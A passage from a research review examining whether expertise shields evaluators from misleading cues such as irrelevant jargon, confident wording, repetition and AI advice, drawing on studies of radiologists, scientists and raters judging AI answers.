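| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |

Accounts differ on whether the study found the effect among medical graduates. Eriksson's abstract lists medicine among the fields where he did not find it, but Good Authority's *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2013) counts medical graduates among the people who were impressed. The paper supports neither conclusion. Sixteen medical graduates are too few to distinguish between no effect and one as large as in the humanities and social sciences, and both lie well within the interval.

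The difference between fields was statistically reliable overall (p = 0.006). Experience with research did not seem to help, since people who had read more than 100 research reports were at least as impressed by the equation as those who had read between 10 and 100.

This only appears to support the idea that expertise protects people within their own field, because the abstracts were about anthropology and sociology, not mathematics. The equation impressed the humanities and social science graduates, whose fields were closer to those topics, but not the mathematicians, scientists and engineers, who were judging work outside their field. If knowing the topic protected people, the results should have been the other way round.

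A better explanation is that people need to know about the cue. An engineer who knows little about foragers can still see that the symbols in the equation don't correspond to anything in the abstract. A sociologist may know the literature on prisons but assume that the equation makes sense to somebody else. The experts in the neuroscience experiments knew about both the cue and the subject, because they understood the brain terms and research on the mind. Eriksson's experiment partly separates these two kinds of knowledge.

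The study does not fully separate people inside and outside the field because Eriksson did not report how many participants had degrees in sociology or anthropology. Good Authority points out that the broad category could include mathematically minded economists as well as historians. It also calls the study "at best a pilot study" for conclusions about academia, since most participants had only a master's degree. Eriksson notes that he did not test whether mathematical training was what mattered. People who choose to study engineering may differ from people who choose education in other ways, such as how suspicious they are of impressive language.

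### Scientists from several fields

A more direct test would ask scientists from different fields to judge the same explanations. In *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2019) recruited 580 people with graduate-level training in one of six sciences or philosophy. They tested the effect of irrelevant "reductive" language, meaning terms from a more basic science, such as chemistry terms in an explanation of a biological phenomenon. They had previously found that such language makes explanations more attractive to non-experts.

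According to Väth and colleagues, the expert participants gave good explanations an average rating of 1.53 and bad ones −0.66. This difference of about 2.2 points is roughly three times the difference in Väth and colleagues' own sample of laypeople and experts. It suggests that people with graduate training can be quite good at telling an explanation from a restatement. But these averages don't show whether reductive language affected scientists less when they judged their own field, the comparison that would test the claim.

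Peters and colleagues compared several groups of experts using generics, a cue closer to assertiveness. Generics are statements about a whole category without specifying how many of its members they cover. "Exercise improves memory" is a generic, while "exercise improved memory in the people we tested" is more qualified. The conclusions in their experiment came from psychology and biomedical research.

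Psychologists and biomedical researchers found the generics less credible and less generalizable than laypeople did. Natural scientists, engineers and humanities scholars also had advanced degrees, but their ratings of generalizability did not differ significantly from those of laypeople. Peters and colleagues conclude that the difference probably came from knowledge of the specific field rather than from advanced education or scientific training in general. They suggest that debates about methods and failed replications may have made psychologists and biomedical researchers more cautious.

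This is the best sign so far that caution about sweeping statements can be specific to a field, but it differs from the predicted pattern. The psychologists and biomedical researchers responded more strongly to differences in wording than laypeople did, which would mean their expertise made them more susceptible if wording were only a surface cue. But a generic statement covers more people than a qualified one, so someone who treats the two differently may be reading carefully. The experiment therefore does not isolate a cue that has no bearing on truth.

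Peters and colleagues also warn that experts may have had opinions about the particular findings. The analysis did not separate psychologists' ratings of psychology from their ratings of biomedical research, so the caution might extend to an adjacent field.

### The Dr. Fox lecture

Participants in all these experiments read a text. Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly (1973) used a lecture instead. They hired an actor who looked distinguished and sounded authoritative, gave him a fictitious biography and introduced him as Dr. Fox. According to Armstrong (1980), he lectured on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", a subject he knew nothing about. The talk consisted of contradictory statements, invented words, false logic and references to unrelated topics.

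Dr. Fox gave the lecture three times to a total of 55 people, including psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators. He spoke for an hour, then took part in a half-hour discussion. In a questionnaire afterwards, the audience described the lecture as clear and stimulating, and nobody realized that it was nonsense.

The Dr. Fox study is often cited as a warning about experts outside their field, but it had no comparison group of game theorists who heard the same lecture. *The Dr. Fox Effect* (Knight, 1977) gives the original hypothesis, which was about experienced students in a "new learning situation". The subject was therefore unfamiliar by design, and the study never varied this. A game theorist would probably have noticed the false logic, but the study can't show how much the audience's professions mattered. It also had no dull speaker giving the same talk, so it can't separate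 the effect of the speaker's manner from the effect of his biography or of politeness.

It is also unclear what the audience's praise meant, because people can enjoy a lecture without believing they learned much from it. Naftulin and colleagues took the praise as a sign that an expressive speaker can seduce people into thinking they have learned something. *The Doctor Fox Research (1973) Rerevisited* (Peer and Babad, 2014) rejects this "educational seduction" in its subtitle.

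A later experiment, whose abstract appears in Discover magazine, varied the speaker's delivery and the amount of content. The 207 students rated the presentation's effectiveness and took a 26-question test. Their ratings reflected how much content the lecture had only when the delivery was less engaging. An engaging delivery can therefore make ratings less sensitive to content as well as raise them. But students who saw the engaging lectures also did better on the test, so the delivery was more than a surface cue. The experiment also did not compare students from different fields.

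### Is the jargon effect real?

Expertise can protect evaluators from irrelevant jargon only if such jargon affects laypeople. Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), in *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)*, combined 60 experiments with 13,088 participants and found that adding irrelevant neuroscience to an explanation raised its ratings by an average of a quarter of a standard deviation (95% interval 0.18 to 0.31). If ratings follow a normal curve, about 60% of people who read an explanation with neuroscience would rate it above the average rating from people who read one without.

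The effect varied greatly between experiments. Bennett and McLaughlin estimate that the effect in a new experiment could be anywhere from −0.22 to 0.72, so a small negative effect would not be surprising. They also found signs of publication bias, in which positive results are published more easily than null results, so the true average may be smaller.

The strength of the effect depended partly on what the researchers measured. It was stronger when people rated their satisfaction or how well they thought they understood something, and weaker when they rated how convincing an explanation was or reached a verdict as mock jurors. Judging whether a claim is true is more like reaching a verdict than rating satisfaction, so experiments like Weisberg and colleagues' may overestimate how much jargon affects judgments of truth.

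The evidence for an effect of irrelevant jargon from other sciences is weaker. In *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) tried three times to reproduce the reductive effect in preregistered online experiments, but did not find it. Their materials were similar to the original ones, and in some cases identical. An earlier conference poster about the experiments, *The Effects of Reductive Explanations, Scientific Topic, and Political Attitudes* (Lonergan, Nagel and colleagues, 2023), reports no difference between politicized and other topics, or between conservatives and liberals, so an effect in one of these groups is less likely to have been hidden in the average. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the effect may be weaker than researchers had thought, or may be changing over time.

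FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists another failed attempt to reproduce the original study. In that attempt, the reductive language had no significant effect (p = 0.376), but neither did the quality of the explanations (p = 0.062), which had a particularly strong effect in the original study. An experiment that can't clearly detect that effect may not be sensitive enough to detect a smaller effect of jargon, so this failure is weaker evidence than the three preregistered ones.

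Some of the disagreement may come from the quality of the explanations. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine preregistered experiments with 6,698 participants and found that jargon helps only when an explanation has an obvious gap. One topic was why some candy gives off sparks when crushed. The circular explanation was roughly that crushing candy can produce visible light. The jargon version added references to colliding charged leptons and electromagnetic waves.

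Circular explanations had an average satisfaction rating of 2.81 without jargon, and adding jargon raised it by 0.68. Complete explanations, which described each step between cause and effect, averaged 4.40 in a separate experiment. The increase from jargon was therefore about two-fifths of the difference between circular and complete explanations. Adding jargon to complete explanations had no reliable effect, and replacing their ordinary words with jargon lowered satisfaction by 0.39.

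Laypeople seem to notice the gap in a circular explanation but assume that the terms they don't understand fill it. Explanations with jargon seemed less "gappy" to them, even when Cruz and Lombrozo used invented words such as "dryholysis". In another experiment, participants rated an explanation, wrote their own, and then rated the original again. Their satisfaction with circular explanations fell by 0.42 if the explanation contained jargon and rose by 0.13 if it didn't. Trying to explain apparently made people notice that the jargon had not helped.

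This account would explain why neuroscientists resist irrelevant neuroscience. A neuroscientist who reads about frontal-lobe circuits knows what the term means and can see that the gap is still there. The account would also explain the engineers' response to the equation. But Cruz and Lombrozo tested only laypeople, and their results conflict on one point with those of Väth and colleagues, who found no reliable difference between the effects of neuroscience on good and bad explanations. That sample may have been too small and varied to detect one.

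### Experts judging AI answers

No published experiment on AI answers seems to have varied the evaluator's field and the answer's tone and truth together. *Style Over Substance* (2023), which comes close in some respects, had expert and crowdsourced annotators compare answers that differed in length, language quality and number of factual errors. The researchers turned these choices into scores using Elo, a chess rating system in which beating stronger opponents earns more points.

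When crowdsourced annotators judged accuracy, short correct answers had an Elo rating of 963 and short answers with several major factual errors had a rating of 955. Under the usual Elo formula, the correct answer would win about 51% of the time. The experts were good at finding factual errors, though they missed some. But when they judged helpfulness, they preferred long answers more strongly than the crowdsourced annotators did.

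An evaluator can be good at spotting errors and still favor a surface feature such as length when judging helpfulness. Preferring longer answers is not necessarily a mistake, since they may be more helpful. The experiment did not vary assertiveness, and it compared experts with crowdworkers rather than with experts in other fields, so it mainly shows a difference in how well the two groups spot errors.

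A more recent result casts doubt on whether expertise protects people even inside their own field. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI assistants tried to persuade participants on questions about physics, logic and probability. Participants who reported more expertise in these subjects were no more resistant overall (p = 0.40), and in probability they were slightly easier to persuade. Participants who enjoyed effortful thinking more were harder to persuade, by about 4 percentage points per standard deviation of that trait.

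This is indirect evidence against the second part of the claim. People can misjudge their own expertise, and someone who feels confident about probability may know less than a professional statistician. The comparison also measured the total effect of the AI's persuasion, including its arguments, so a confident tone could still affect experts less than novices if something else persuaded the experts more.

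### From jargon to an assertive tone

Comparing irrelevant jargon with an assertive tone is useful because both can make a text seem more authoritative without making its claims more likely to be true. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins found that the effect of irrelevant neuroscience doesn't depend on difficult words, since simply mentioning the brain worked as well as neuroscience jargon.

But jargon and confidence seem to work differently. According to Cruz and Lombrozo, jargon made the source seem more expert in both circular and complete explanations, yet it increased satisfaction only in the circular ones. Seeming knowledgeable was therefore not enough to make an explanation more satisfying. With the confidence heuristic, seeming knowledgeable can be enough to persuade people, even without an explanation. For example, "Verapamil is safe in heart failure" is only a claim, so a confident tone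 can't work by seeming to fill in a missing step of an explanation.

In the crowdworker experiment by Hosking and colleagues, assertive wording had a significant effect on reported errors but complex language did not, which is another reason not to treat the cues as interchangeable.

These experiments are also limited by the material people judged. A circular explanation of a real finding is unhelpful but not false, and Eriksson's abstracts described real studies, so someone who rates either too highly has not accepted a false claim. The experiments therefore can't show whether a cue makes people accept more false claims (false alarms), which is the main worry when people check AI answers for errors.

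The most important difference between irrelevant jargon and a confident tone is that people who know the field can recognize the jargon as irrelevant, but a confident tone contains nothing they can check. A cardiologist can see that a remark about frontal-lobe circuits explains nothing about heart failure. She can protect herself against a confident tone only by knowing whether the claim is true or by distrusting confident claims in general.

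Experiments with jargon may therefore exaggerate how much protection people lose outside their field. A cardiologist who reads about contracts lacks knowledge of the subject, and she also faces unfamiliar terms if the text uses jargon. A confident tone doesn't add that second difficulty, and whatever she has learned from hearing confident colleagues be wrong could still help her.

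## How experts are misled inside their own field

A cardiologist can know that verapamil makes some kinds of heart failure worse and still approve an answer that recommends it. The fact may not come to mind while she reads. She may remember it but assume the AI system considered something she didn't. Or she may understand the topic less well than she thinks, so she sees no reason to check. Researchers have studied each of these failures, mostly without AI answers, and their results limit the sense in which expertise protects evaluators inside their own field.

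### Knowing a fact without using it

People tend to believe a statement more if they have seen it before. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali et al., 2026) combined 182 studies of this tendency, with 31,184 participants. The usual explanation is that familiar statements take less effort to process, which is called fluency, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

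Fazio and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, found that repetition made statements more believable even when participants already knew the relevant facts. This failure to use stored knowledge is called knowledge neglect. Psychologists had long assumed that repetition persuades only people who don't know the answer, so reading twice that the Atlantic is the largest ocean shouldn't persuade anyone who knows the Pacific is larger. In the standard procedure for testing the effect, participants first rate how interesting some statements are, then judge whether those statements and a set of new ones are true.

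The experiment has several features needed to test the claim about expertise. The same people judged statements inside and outside their knowledge, some of the statements were false, and the cue changed while the content stayed the same. But the cue was repetition rather than tone, and "knowledge" meant knowing single facts about subjects such as oceans, not professional training.

Fazio and colleagues also compared two models of how people reach these judgments. In one, people search their memory first, and fluency matters only if the search fails. In the other, fluency comes first, and people search their memory only if fluency hasn't already settled the matter. If K is the chance of retrieving the relevant fact, F the chance that fluency leads to the answer "true", and G the chance of guessing "true", the chance of accepting a false statement is

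knowledge first: (1 − K) × (F + (1 − F) × G)

fluency first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

To see why the order matters, suppose that people guess "true" half the time and repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.2.

| | New false statement | Repeated false statement | Cue effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the subject (K = 0.9), knowledge first | 5.5% | 6% | 0.5 points |
| Knows the subject (K = 0.9), fluency first | 14.5% | 24% | 9.5 points |
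| Knows nothing (K = 0), either model | 55% | 60% | 5 points |

If knowledge comes first, it almost eliminates the cue effect. If fluency comes first, the knowledgeable person still accepts far fewer false statements than the ignorant one, but repetition affects her more, because the ignorant person would have guessed "true" half the time anyway. An expert could then be more easily swayed in her own field, contrary to the claim, even though she is much more accurate there. In the signal detection terms that Schmidt and Heck (2024) use in *New Preprint on Repetition-Based Truth Effect*, repetition shifts the threshold for answering "true" among people who lack the knowledge when knowledge comes first, and reduces discrimination between true and false statements when fluency comes first.

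The fluency-first model fitted the 2015 data better, but newer work favors the knowledge-first model. Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, found a mathematical flaw in the original knowledge-first model. They fixed it and allowed for false statements being harder to refute than true ones are to confirm. The two models then fitted seven existing data sets about equally well, so the earlier results could not show whether knowledge or fluency comes first.

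Shechter and Klauer next showed 198 people some blatantly implausible false statements. Repetition had a standardized effect of 0.17 on these, compared with 0.25 on ordinary false statements and 0.37 on true ones. Only the knowledge-first model fitted the results. In a second experiment, 126 students saw a hint before each statement. For example, a helpful hint for the claim that a helicopter is an airplane without an engine was that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't. Helpful hints made people much better at telling true from false, but did not measurably shrink the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fitted better than its rival, though this time neither fitted well.

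Knowledge therefore seems to weaken this cue when a falsehood is glaring, but the evidence is mixed for the subtler errors that an expert rater is there to catch. Fazio and colleagues' work suggests a reason why subtle errors get through. They checked what each person knew by showing the true and false versions together, and choosing between them is easier than rejecting the false one when it appears alone. Similarly, a cardiologist might easily pick the safer of two drugs, yet miss the danger in a smooth paragraph that mentions only verapamil.

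A reader's goal also matters. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, found no effect of repetition when people focused on accuracy while processing statements. A rater who looks for errors from the first sentence may therefore be harder to mislead than one who reads for a general impression and considers the facts afterwards.

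### Deferring to a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Its best-known mechanism is anchoring. A doctor who sees a suggested diagnosis before forming her own may look for features that fit it and overlook the rest.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave chest X-rays and diagnostic advice to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. The internal and emergency physicians often read chest X-rays but have less training in it, so for them the task belonged to an adjacent field. Each participant saw eight cases, six with correct advice and two with a wrong diagnosis supported by plausible findings. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half of the participants believed it came from an AI system and the other half believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

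The figures for accepting advice in the table are calculated from the results that Gaube and colleagues report.

| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | about 90% | about 75% |
| Accepted wrong advice | about 50% | about 62% |
| Accepted wrong advice in both cases | 28% | 42% |
| Rejected wrong advice in both cases | 28% | 17% |

The radiologists did clearly better than the other physicians, although they still accepted wrong advice half the time. The acceptance rates correspond to a discrimination (d′) of about 1.3 for the radiologists and 0.4 for the others. The radiologists' training made them better at telling good advice from bad, but it did not make their threshold for accepting advice stricter.

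These figures don't show how much harm the advice did, because nobody read the X-rays without it. Some of the cases were difficult, and physicians might have made the same mistakes unaided. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 healthcare professionals that did measure unaided accuracy. Wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy below that baseline.

The experiment by Gaube and colleagues isolated one surface cue, the label on the advice. Radiologists rated the same advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when it was labeled as coming from an AI system, while the other physicians showed no reliable difference. If anything, the specialists' opinions were more sensitive to this cue than those of the near-specialists. But the label didn't reliably change the final diagnoses of either group, and the radiologists followed the AI advice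 as often as the human advice they rated more highly. Studies that only ask experts how much they trust an answer can therefore mislead.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues compared 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience. The radiologists assigned mammograms to the standard breast-imaging categories, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then included 12 wrong ones in the next 40. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

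| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

When the system's suggestions were correct, the three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still got most of these mammograms wrong. A hospital that tested its radiologists only on cases the system got right would therefore see little benefit from experience.

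Advice from a reliable system is evidence about the answer, so a suggested diagnosis is not strictly a surface cue, and deferring to it can be sensible. These experiments show how far experts can resist a wrong recommendation, but not whether a confident tone makes this harder. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, assured language could make automation bias more likely, but notes that the studies it identified did not test this directly.

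### Trials with language models

Most of the prominent trials of physicians using language models measure overall performance, not how often physicians accept false advice. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases, either with GPT-4 and conventional resources or with conventional resources alone. Median reasoning scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference of 2 points had a 95% interval from −4 to 8, so GPT-4 could have helped or hurt. In another trial, with 92 physicians, GPT-4 improved scores for managing patients by 6.5 points. Neither trial included planted errors in the model's advice, so the scores combine the gains from good suggestions with the losses from bad ones. Physicians in the second trial could have accepted quite a few false claims and still scored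 higher with GPT-4 than without it.

Results for experts were more encouraging in a trial where the errors arose naturally. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical language model, and reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. One response included a heart scan finding that the scan report did not explicitly mention. The cardiologists identified hallucinations most of the time, and pairing them with the model led to fewer errors overall. But the 6.5% includes only the hallucinations they noticed and reported. Counting the errors they missed would require someone else to check the same responses, or a test with planted errors.

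### Thinking one knows more than one does

In both previous failures, the expert has the knowledge she needs. She can also lack that knowledge without realizing it, and feeling like an expert may make this worse.

In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning asked people how familiar they were with various terms, some of them made up. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about personal finance claimed more familiarity with made-up financial concepts, even when the analysis controlled for their actual knowledge. The pattern was specific to the subject, so people who felt knowledgeable about biology overclaimed in biology. The pattern held even when people were warned that some terms were fictitious, which makes it less likely that they were just trying to impress the researchers. Making people feel more expert in geography also led them to claim familiarity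 with places that don't exist.

In *The Curse of Expertise* (2016), Fisher and Keil asked people to rate how well they could explain topics from their own college major. After writing out full explanations, people found that they understood less than they had thought. Fisher and Keil argue that people don't realize how much detail they have forgotten since they studied the subject. Cruz and Lombrozo found that laypeople were less impressed by circular jargon when they wrote their own explanations, so writing explanations may help people notice gaps in other people's explanations too.

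Overclaiming is the only one of these failures that could make expertise a disadvantage. An outsider may look up an unfamiliar term, while someone who thinks she recognizes it will read on. However, the experiments by Atir and colleagues measured how expert people felt, and in a profession the people who feel expert usually do know more. A specialist may be too ready to recognize an invented term and still reject more false claims than an outsider, because she knows more of the real terms. Participants did not judge any answers, so the results can't show which effect is larger.

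### What experts check in AI answers

Few people know a paper better than its author. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists and engineers with 10 to 45 years of research experience to judge AI answers about their own papers. Each expert chose three papers and wrote twelve questions about them. In a two-hour session, they first commented freely on the answers, then reviewed them again using a list of 34 questions about possible errors.

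Without the list, all ten noticed places where the system had misinterpreted their papers. One asked what a diffractive optic is and got a sophisticated answer about reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. He pointed out that such an optic works by diffraction, as its name suggests. An outsider would probably accept a plausible error of this kind.

Only one of the ten experts checked the citations' accuracy unprompted. Others found mistakes by chance, such as one who noticed errors in their own name. Many more found fabricated details when they had the list in front of them. The paper's table counts eight experts, although its text names only five.

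A careful student with a copy of the paper could have caught the citation errors. In an earlier round of the study, the system had cited page 13 of a ten-page article and the nineteenth table of a paper with four. The experts were good at catching errors that required their knowledge, but they often missed ones that anyone could have found by looking. Hiring someone who knows the subject even better wouldn't help with these, but a checklist might. The study doesn't prove that the checklist helped, since the experts were also reading the answers for a second time and there was no group of outsiders to compare them with. The answers came from Mixtral 8x7B, a small, older model, so the number of errors is weak evidence about current systems.

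Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, planted errors in the output of an AI judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve raters with teaching experience scored twelve videos on their own, then saw the AI's scores and reasons and said how far they agreed. The researchers warned the raters that the AI could be wrong, but did not tell them that some of its scores had been replaced with others at least two points away.

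Even after an explicit warning, the raters disagreed with the AI's score in only 44% of cases where it was a planted error, and in 10% of cases where it was correct. They caught 29% of the planted errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. The damage was limited because they had already formed their own judgments, and they changed their own scores in only 21% of cases in response to a planted error. The physicians in Gaube and colleagues' study had not formed a judgment first, because the advice appeared together with the X-ray.

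The raters whom Dong and colleagues call experts had teaching experience, but they weren't necessarily experts in the subject of each video. One video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. The AI judge flagged the error, but all twelve raters had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The researchers also excluded planted errors that required knowledge from outside the video. The 44% therefore measures how well experienced teachers check an AI's judgment of teaching, not how well subject experts check its judgment of content in their own field.

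### Less often misled than whom?

These failures refute the claim that an expert's judgment is safe inside the field, but not the weaker claim that expertise gives some protection there. Radiologists accepted half of the wrong advice, while doctors in emergency medicine accepted 62%. In the study by Weisberg and colleagues, neuroscientists were also better than novices at resisting irrelevant neuroscience.

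The comparisons in medicine probably understate the advantage, since even the least successful groups were physicians. A contract lawyer looking at a chest X-ray would have almost no knowledge with which to question a wrong diagnosis. But the radiologists differ from their colleagues mainly in discrimination rather than in resistance to a cue. The research on repetition is a better test of whether knowledge reduces a cue effect, and the result depends on how obvious the falsehood is.

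Working conditions may partly explain the experts' failures. Gaube and colleagues told participants that the study would take 10 to 15 minutes, which leaves less than two minutes per X-ray. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suspect that their experts skipped the citations partly because checking them was a burden in a limited session, and partly because the experts didn't know how often language models invent them. In the trial where GPT-4 improved patient management, physicians with access to it spent about two minutes longer on each case, but the trial can't show whether the extra time caused the improvement.

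Time pressure could also shrink the gap between experts and outsiders. It reduced discrimination in the headline experiment by Sultan and colleagues, and an expert has more discrimination to lose than someone who is nearly guessing. It is not known whether this happens to experts who rate AI answers, because none of the studies of expert checking described here assigned some experts more time than others.

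The effect of incentives is also untested, but the study designs show what the incentives were. The physicians took part for a place in a raffle, and the scientists were unpaid. Accepting a diagnosis took one click, while rejecting it meant typing an alternative. Accepting an answer is also less work for a rater who earns a fixed fee per answer and has to document the errors she finds.

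## What experts bring to a field that is not theirs

A cardiologist who rates an answer about contract law doesn't know the law, but she has years of practice in weighing medical evidence and may know how to look up an unfamiliar claim. If these skills also work on contracts, her expertise protects her outside her field too. But she is also used to being right, which could make her overconfident in a field where she is often wrong.

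### Reasoning skills that transfer

Twentieth-century psychologists mostly doubted that training in one subject improves reasoning about another. Edward Thorndike had found that even practice at estimating the areas of rectangles helped little with rectangles of a different size and shape. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988), in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, argued that psychologists had generalized too broadly from a small set of skills.

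They gave a reasoning test to students who were starting graduate programs in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry at the University of Michigan, and retested 206 of them two years later. Many questions had nothing to do with the students' subjects. In one, a mayor defends an unpopular police chief by saying that crime has fallen by 12% since the chief took office. Students had to choose the evidence that would most weaken this defense, which was that crime had fallen by 18% in the two most comparable cities nearby. Another question asked why the best batting average two weeks into a baseball season is higher than any player has ever managed over a whole season. (A short run of games leaves more room for luck.)

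The psychology and medical students became much better at statistical and methodological questions like these, while the law and chemistry students did not measurably improve. The psychology, medical and law students, but not the chemistry students, improved at problems that involved checking "if... then" rules, such as a rule that anyone entering a country must have a cholera vaccination.

Only 18 chemistry students took the retest, so Lehman and colleagues repeated part of the study at the University of California, Los Angeles, comparing first-year with third-year students. The table shows the share of statistical and methodological questions the students answered correctly, adjusted for their admission test scores.

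| Students | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Social, developmental, clinical and personality psychology | 40.5% | 64.2% |
| Physiological and experimental psychology | 47.4% | 36.1% |
| Chemistry | 29.0% | 33.8% |

Only the 24-point improvement in the social branches of psychology was statistically reliable. The decline in the other branches is based on 17 students. Lehman and colleagues suggest that all psychology students learn the rules, but those in the social branches get more practice applying them to everyday events. Two raters with doctorates in psychology may therefore bring different skills to a question about crime rates. But the study covers only the first years of training, and a chemist may learn a good deal about uncertain evidence later in her career.

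These results count against the claim that expertise protects only inside the evaluator's own field, because medical training improved judgments about crime and baseball. But the training helps an evaluator notice faulty inferences, not false statements about rules she doesn't know. Suppose an AI answer claims that a new law made buying a house safer because complaints fell by 12% after it came into force. The cardiologist may well ask whether complaints also fell in places without the law, just as she would ask about the control group in a drug trial. If the answer instead claims that a spoken agreement to sell a house is binding, it contains no faulty inference, and she can reject it only if she knows the rule or looks it up.

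Skill at spotting bad arguments can even cause mistakes. If someone argues that a new law made buying a house safer because complaints fell, the argument is weak, but the conclusion may still be true. A rater who marks the conclusion as false because the argument is weak may be rejecting a true statement.

The study by Lehman and colleagues is evidence that training can improve discrimination outside a person's field. They did not vary the tone of their questions, however, so the study doesn't show whether training also reduces the effect of confident wording there.

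### Sound methods, wrong conclusions

Even good reasoning may not be enough when a person lacks background knowledge. Schunn and Anderson (1999), in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, asked ten psychology professors to investigate the spacing effect, the finding that people remember material better if they spread out their study sessions. Four did research on memory, and the other six worked in the adjacent fields of social or developmental psychology. Thirty undergraduates from various subjects did the same task.

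Participants designed experiments on a computer and saw simulated results. They had up to 40 minutes to decide whether either of two theories explained the spacing effect. According to one theory, spacing helps because people study in more varied contexts. The simulated results contradicted this theory, since changing the context between study sessions made no difference.

The professors from the adjacent fields handled the general parts of the task as well as the memory researchers did. All ten professors considered the theories when they designed their first experiment, and both groups of professors were equally good at noticing when the effect of one variable depended on another. None of the professors justified a conclusion by opinion alone, whereas about a third of the undergraduates did for at least one theory. But all four memory researchers rejected the false theory, while a far smaller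 share of the other participants did.

One reason may be that the memory researchers knew which variables mattered. For example, they more often varied the type of memory test, whose importance is not obvious to an outsider. The groups had only four and six people, however, so the study can illustrate the difference between general skill and specialist knowledge but can't measure its size.

Schunn and Anderson describe an earlier study by Schraagen with a similar result. Psychologists had to design a study of what people taste when they drink Coca-Cola, compared with Pepsi and a store brand. Those who specialized in other areas worked as systematically as the specialists in sensory psychology, but other specialists rated the designs from outside the field much lower. These designs were logical but, for practical reasons, unlikely to work. A well-organized AI answer could have the same flaw,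 and a rater from another field might miss it for the same reason these psychologists did.

Skills also seem to transfer less well to more distant fields. In a study also described by Schunn and Anderson, Voss and colleagues asked participants to propose ways to increase crop production in the Soviet Union. Political scientists who specialized in other regions took time to define the problem, much as the Soviet specialists did, but gave less developed arguments. Chemistry professors approached it no differently from undergraduates. Schunn and Anderson point out that the chemists may have had the necessary skills but lacked the knowledge to use them.

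If general reasoning skills help, an employer might try to teach them to raters, but this could be hard to do quickly. In *Acquiring Expertise in Science*, Schunn and Anderson gave the spacing task to 22 psychology students who had not yet taken a research methods course and 41 who had just finished one. The second group did better on only three of the six skills tested. They were no better at noticing when one variable's effect depended on another, although their instructors reported covering this more than any other skill.

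### When searching the web is not enough

A rater who lacks a specialist fact can try to look it up. The best-known test of how well this works is *GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023), a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had doctorates, or were studying for them, wrote questions in their own fields. Other experts in the same field answered the questions and gave feedback, and the writers could revise them. People with similar training in other fields then tried to answer the questions. They could search the web freely and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average.

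Experts in the field answered 65% of the questions correctly, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognized in retrospect. The outsiders were highly educated and had half an hour with a search engine, but they answered 34% correctly, little better than the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. If people either find the answer or guess at random, the outsiders found it for about 12% of the questions and the experts for about 53%.

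But Rein and colleagues deliberately chose questions for GPQA that would be hard to look up, so their results don't show how often a chemist could check an ordinary claim about biology. That rate is probably well above 12%.

Selecting questions by how well people answered them can further widen the gap between experts and outsiders. The Diamond subset, which developers often use to test AI models, keeps questions that experts answered correctly and most outsiders did not. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a test of graduate-level reasoning that resists "surface-level retrieval".

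Such a filter can create a gap where none exists. Suppose experts and outsiders each have a 50% chance of answering any question correctly. Two experts and three outsiders answer every question, and the filter keeps only questions that both experts and at most one outsider got right. On those questions, the experts score 100% and the outsiders average 25%, purely by luck. The 65% and 34% describe the wider collection rather than the Diamond subset, and the real gap is not just luck. But comparing experts with outsiders on Diamond would exaggerate how much field knowledge matters.

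GPQA also doesn't measure the effect of tone, because participants chose among four answers instead of deciding whether to believe one persuasive answer. The 31-point gap between experts and outsiders is strong evidence that people are less accurate on hard questions outside their field, but it doesn't show that they are easier to persuade there.

### Knowing how to check

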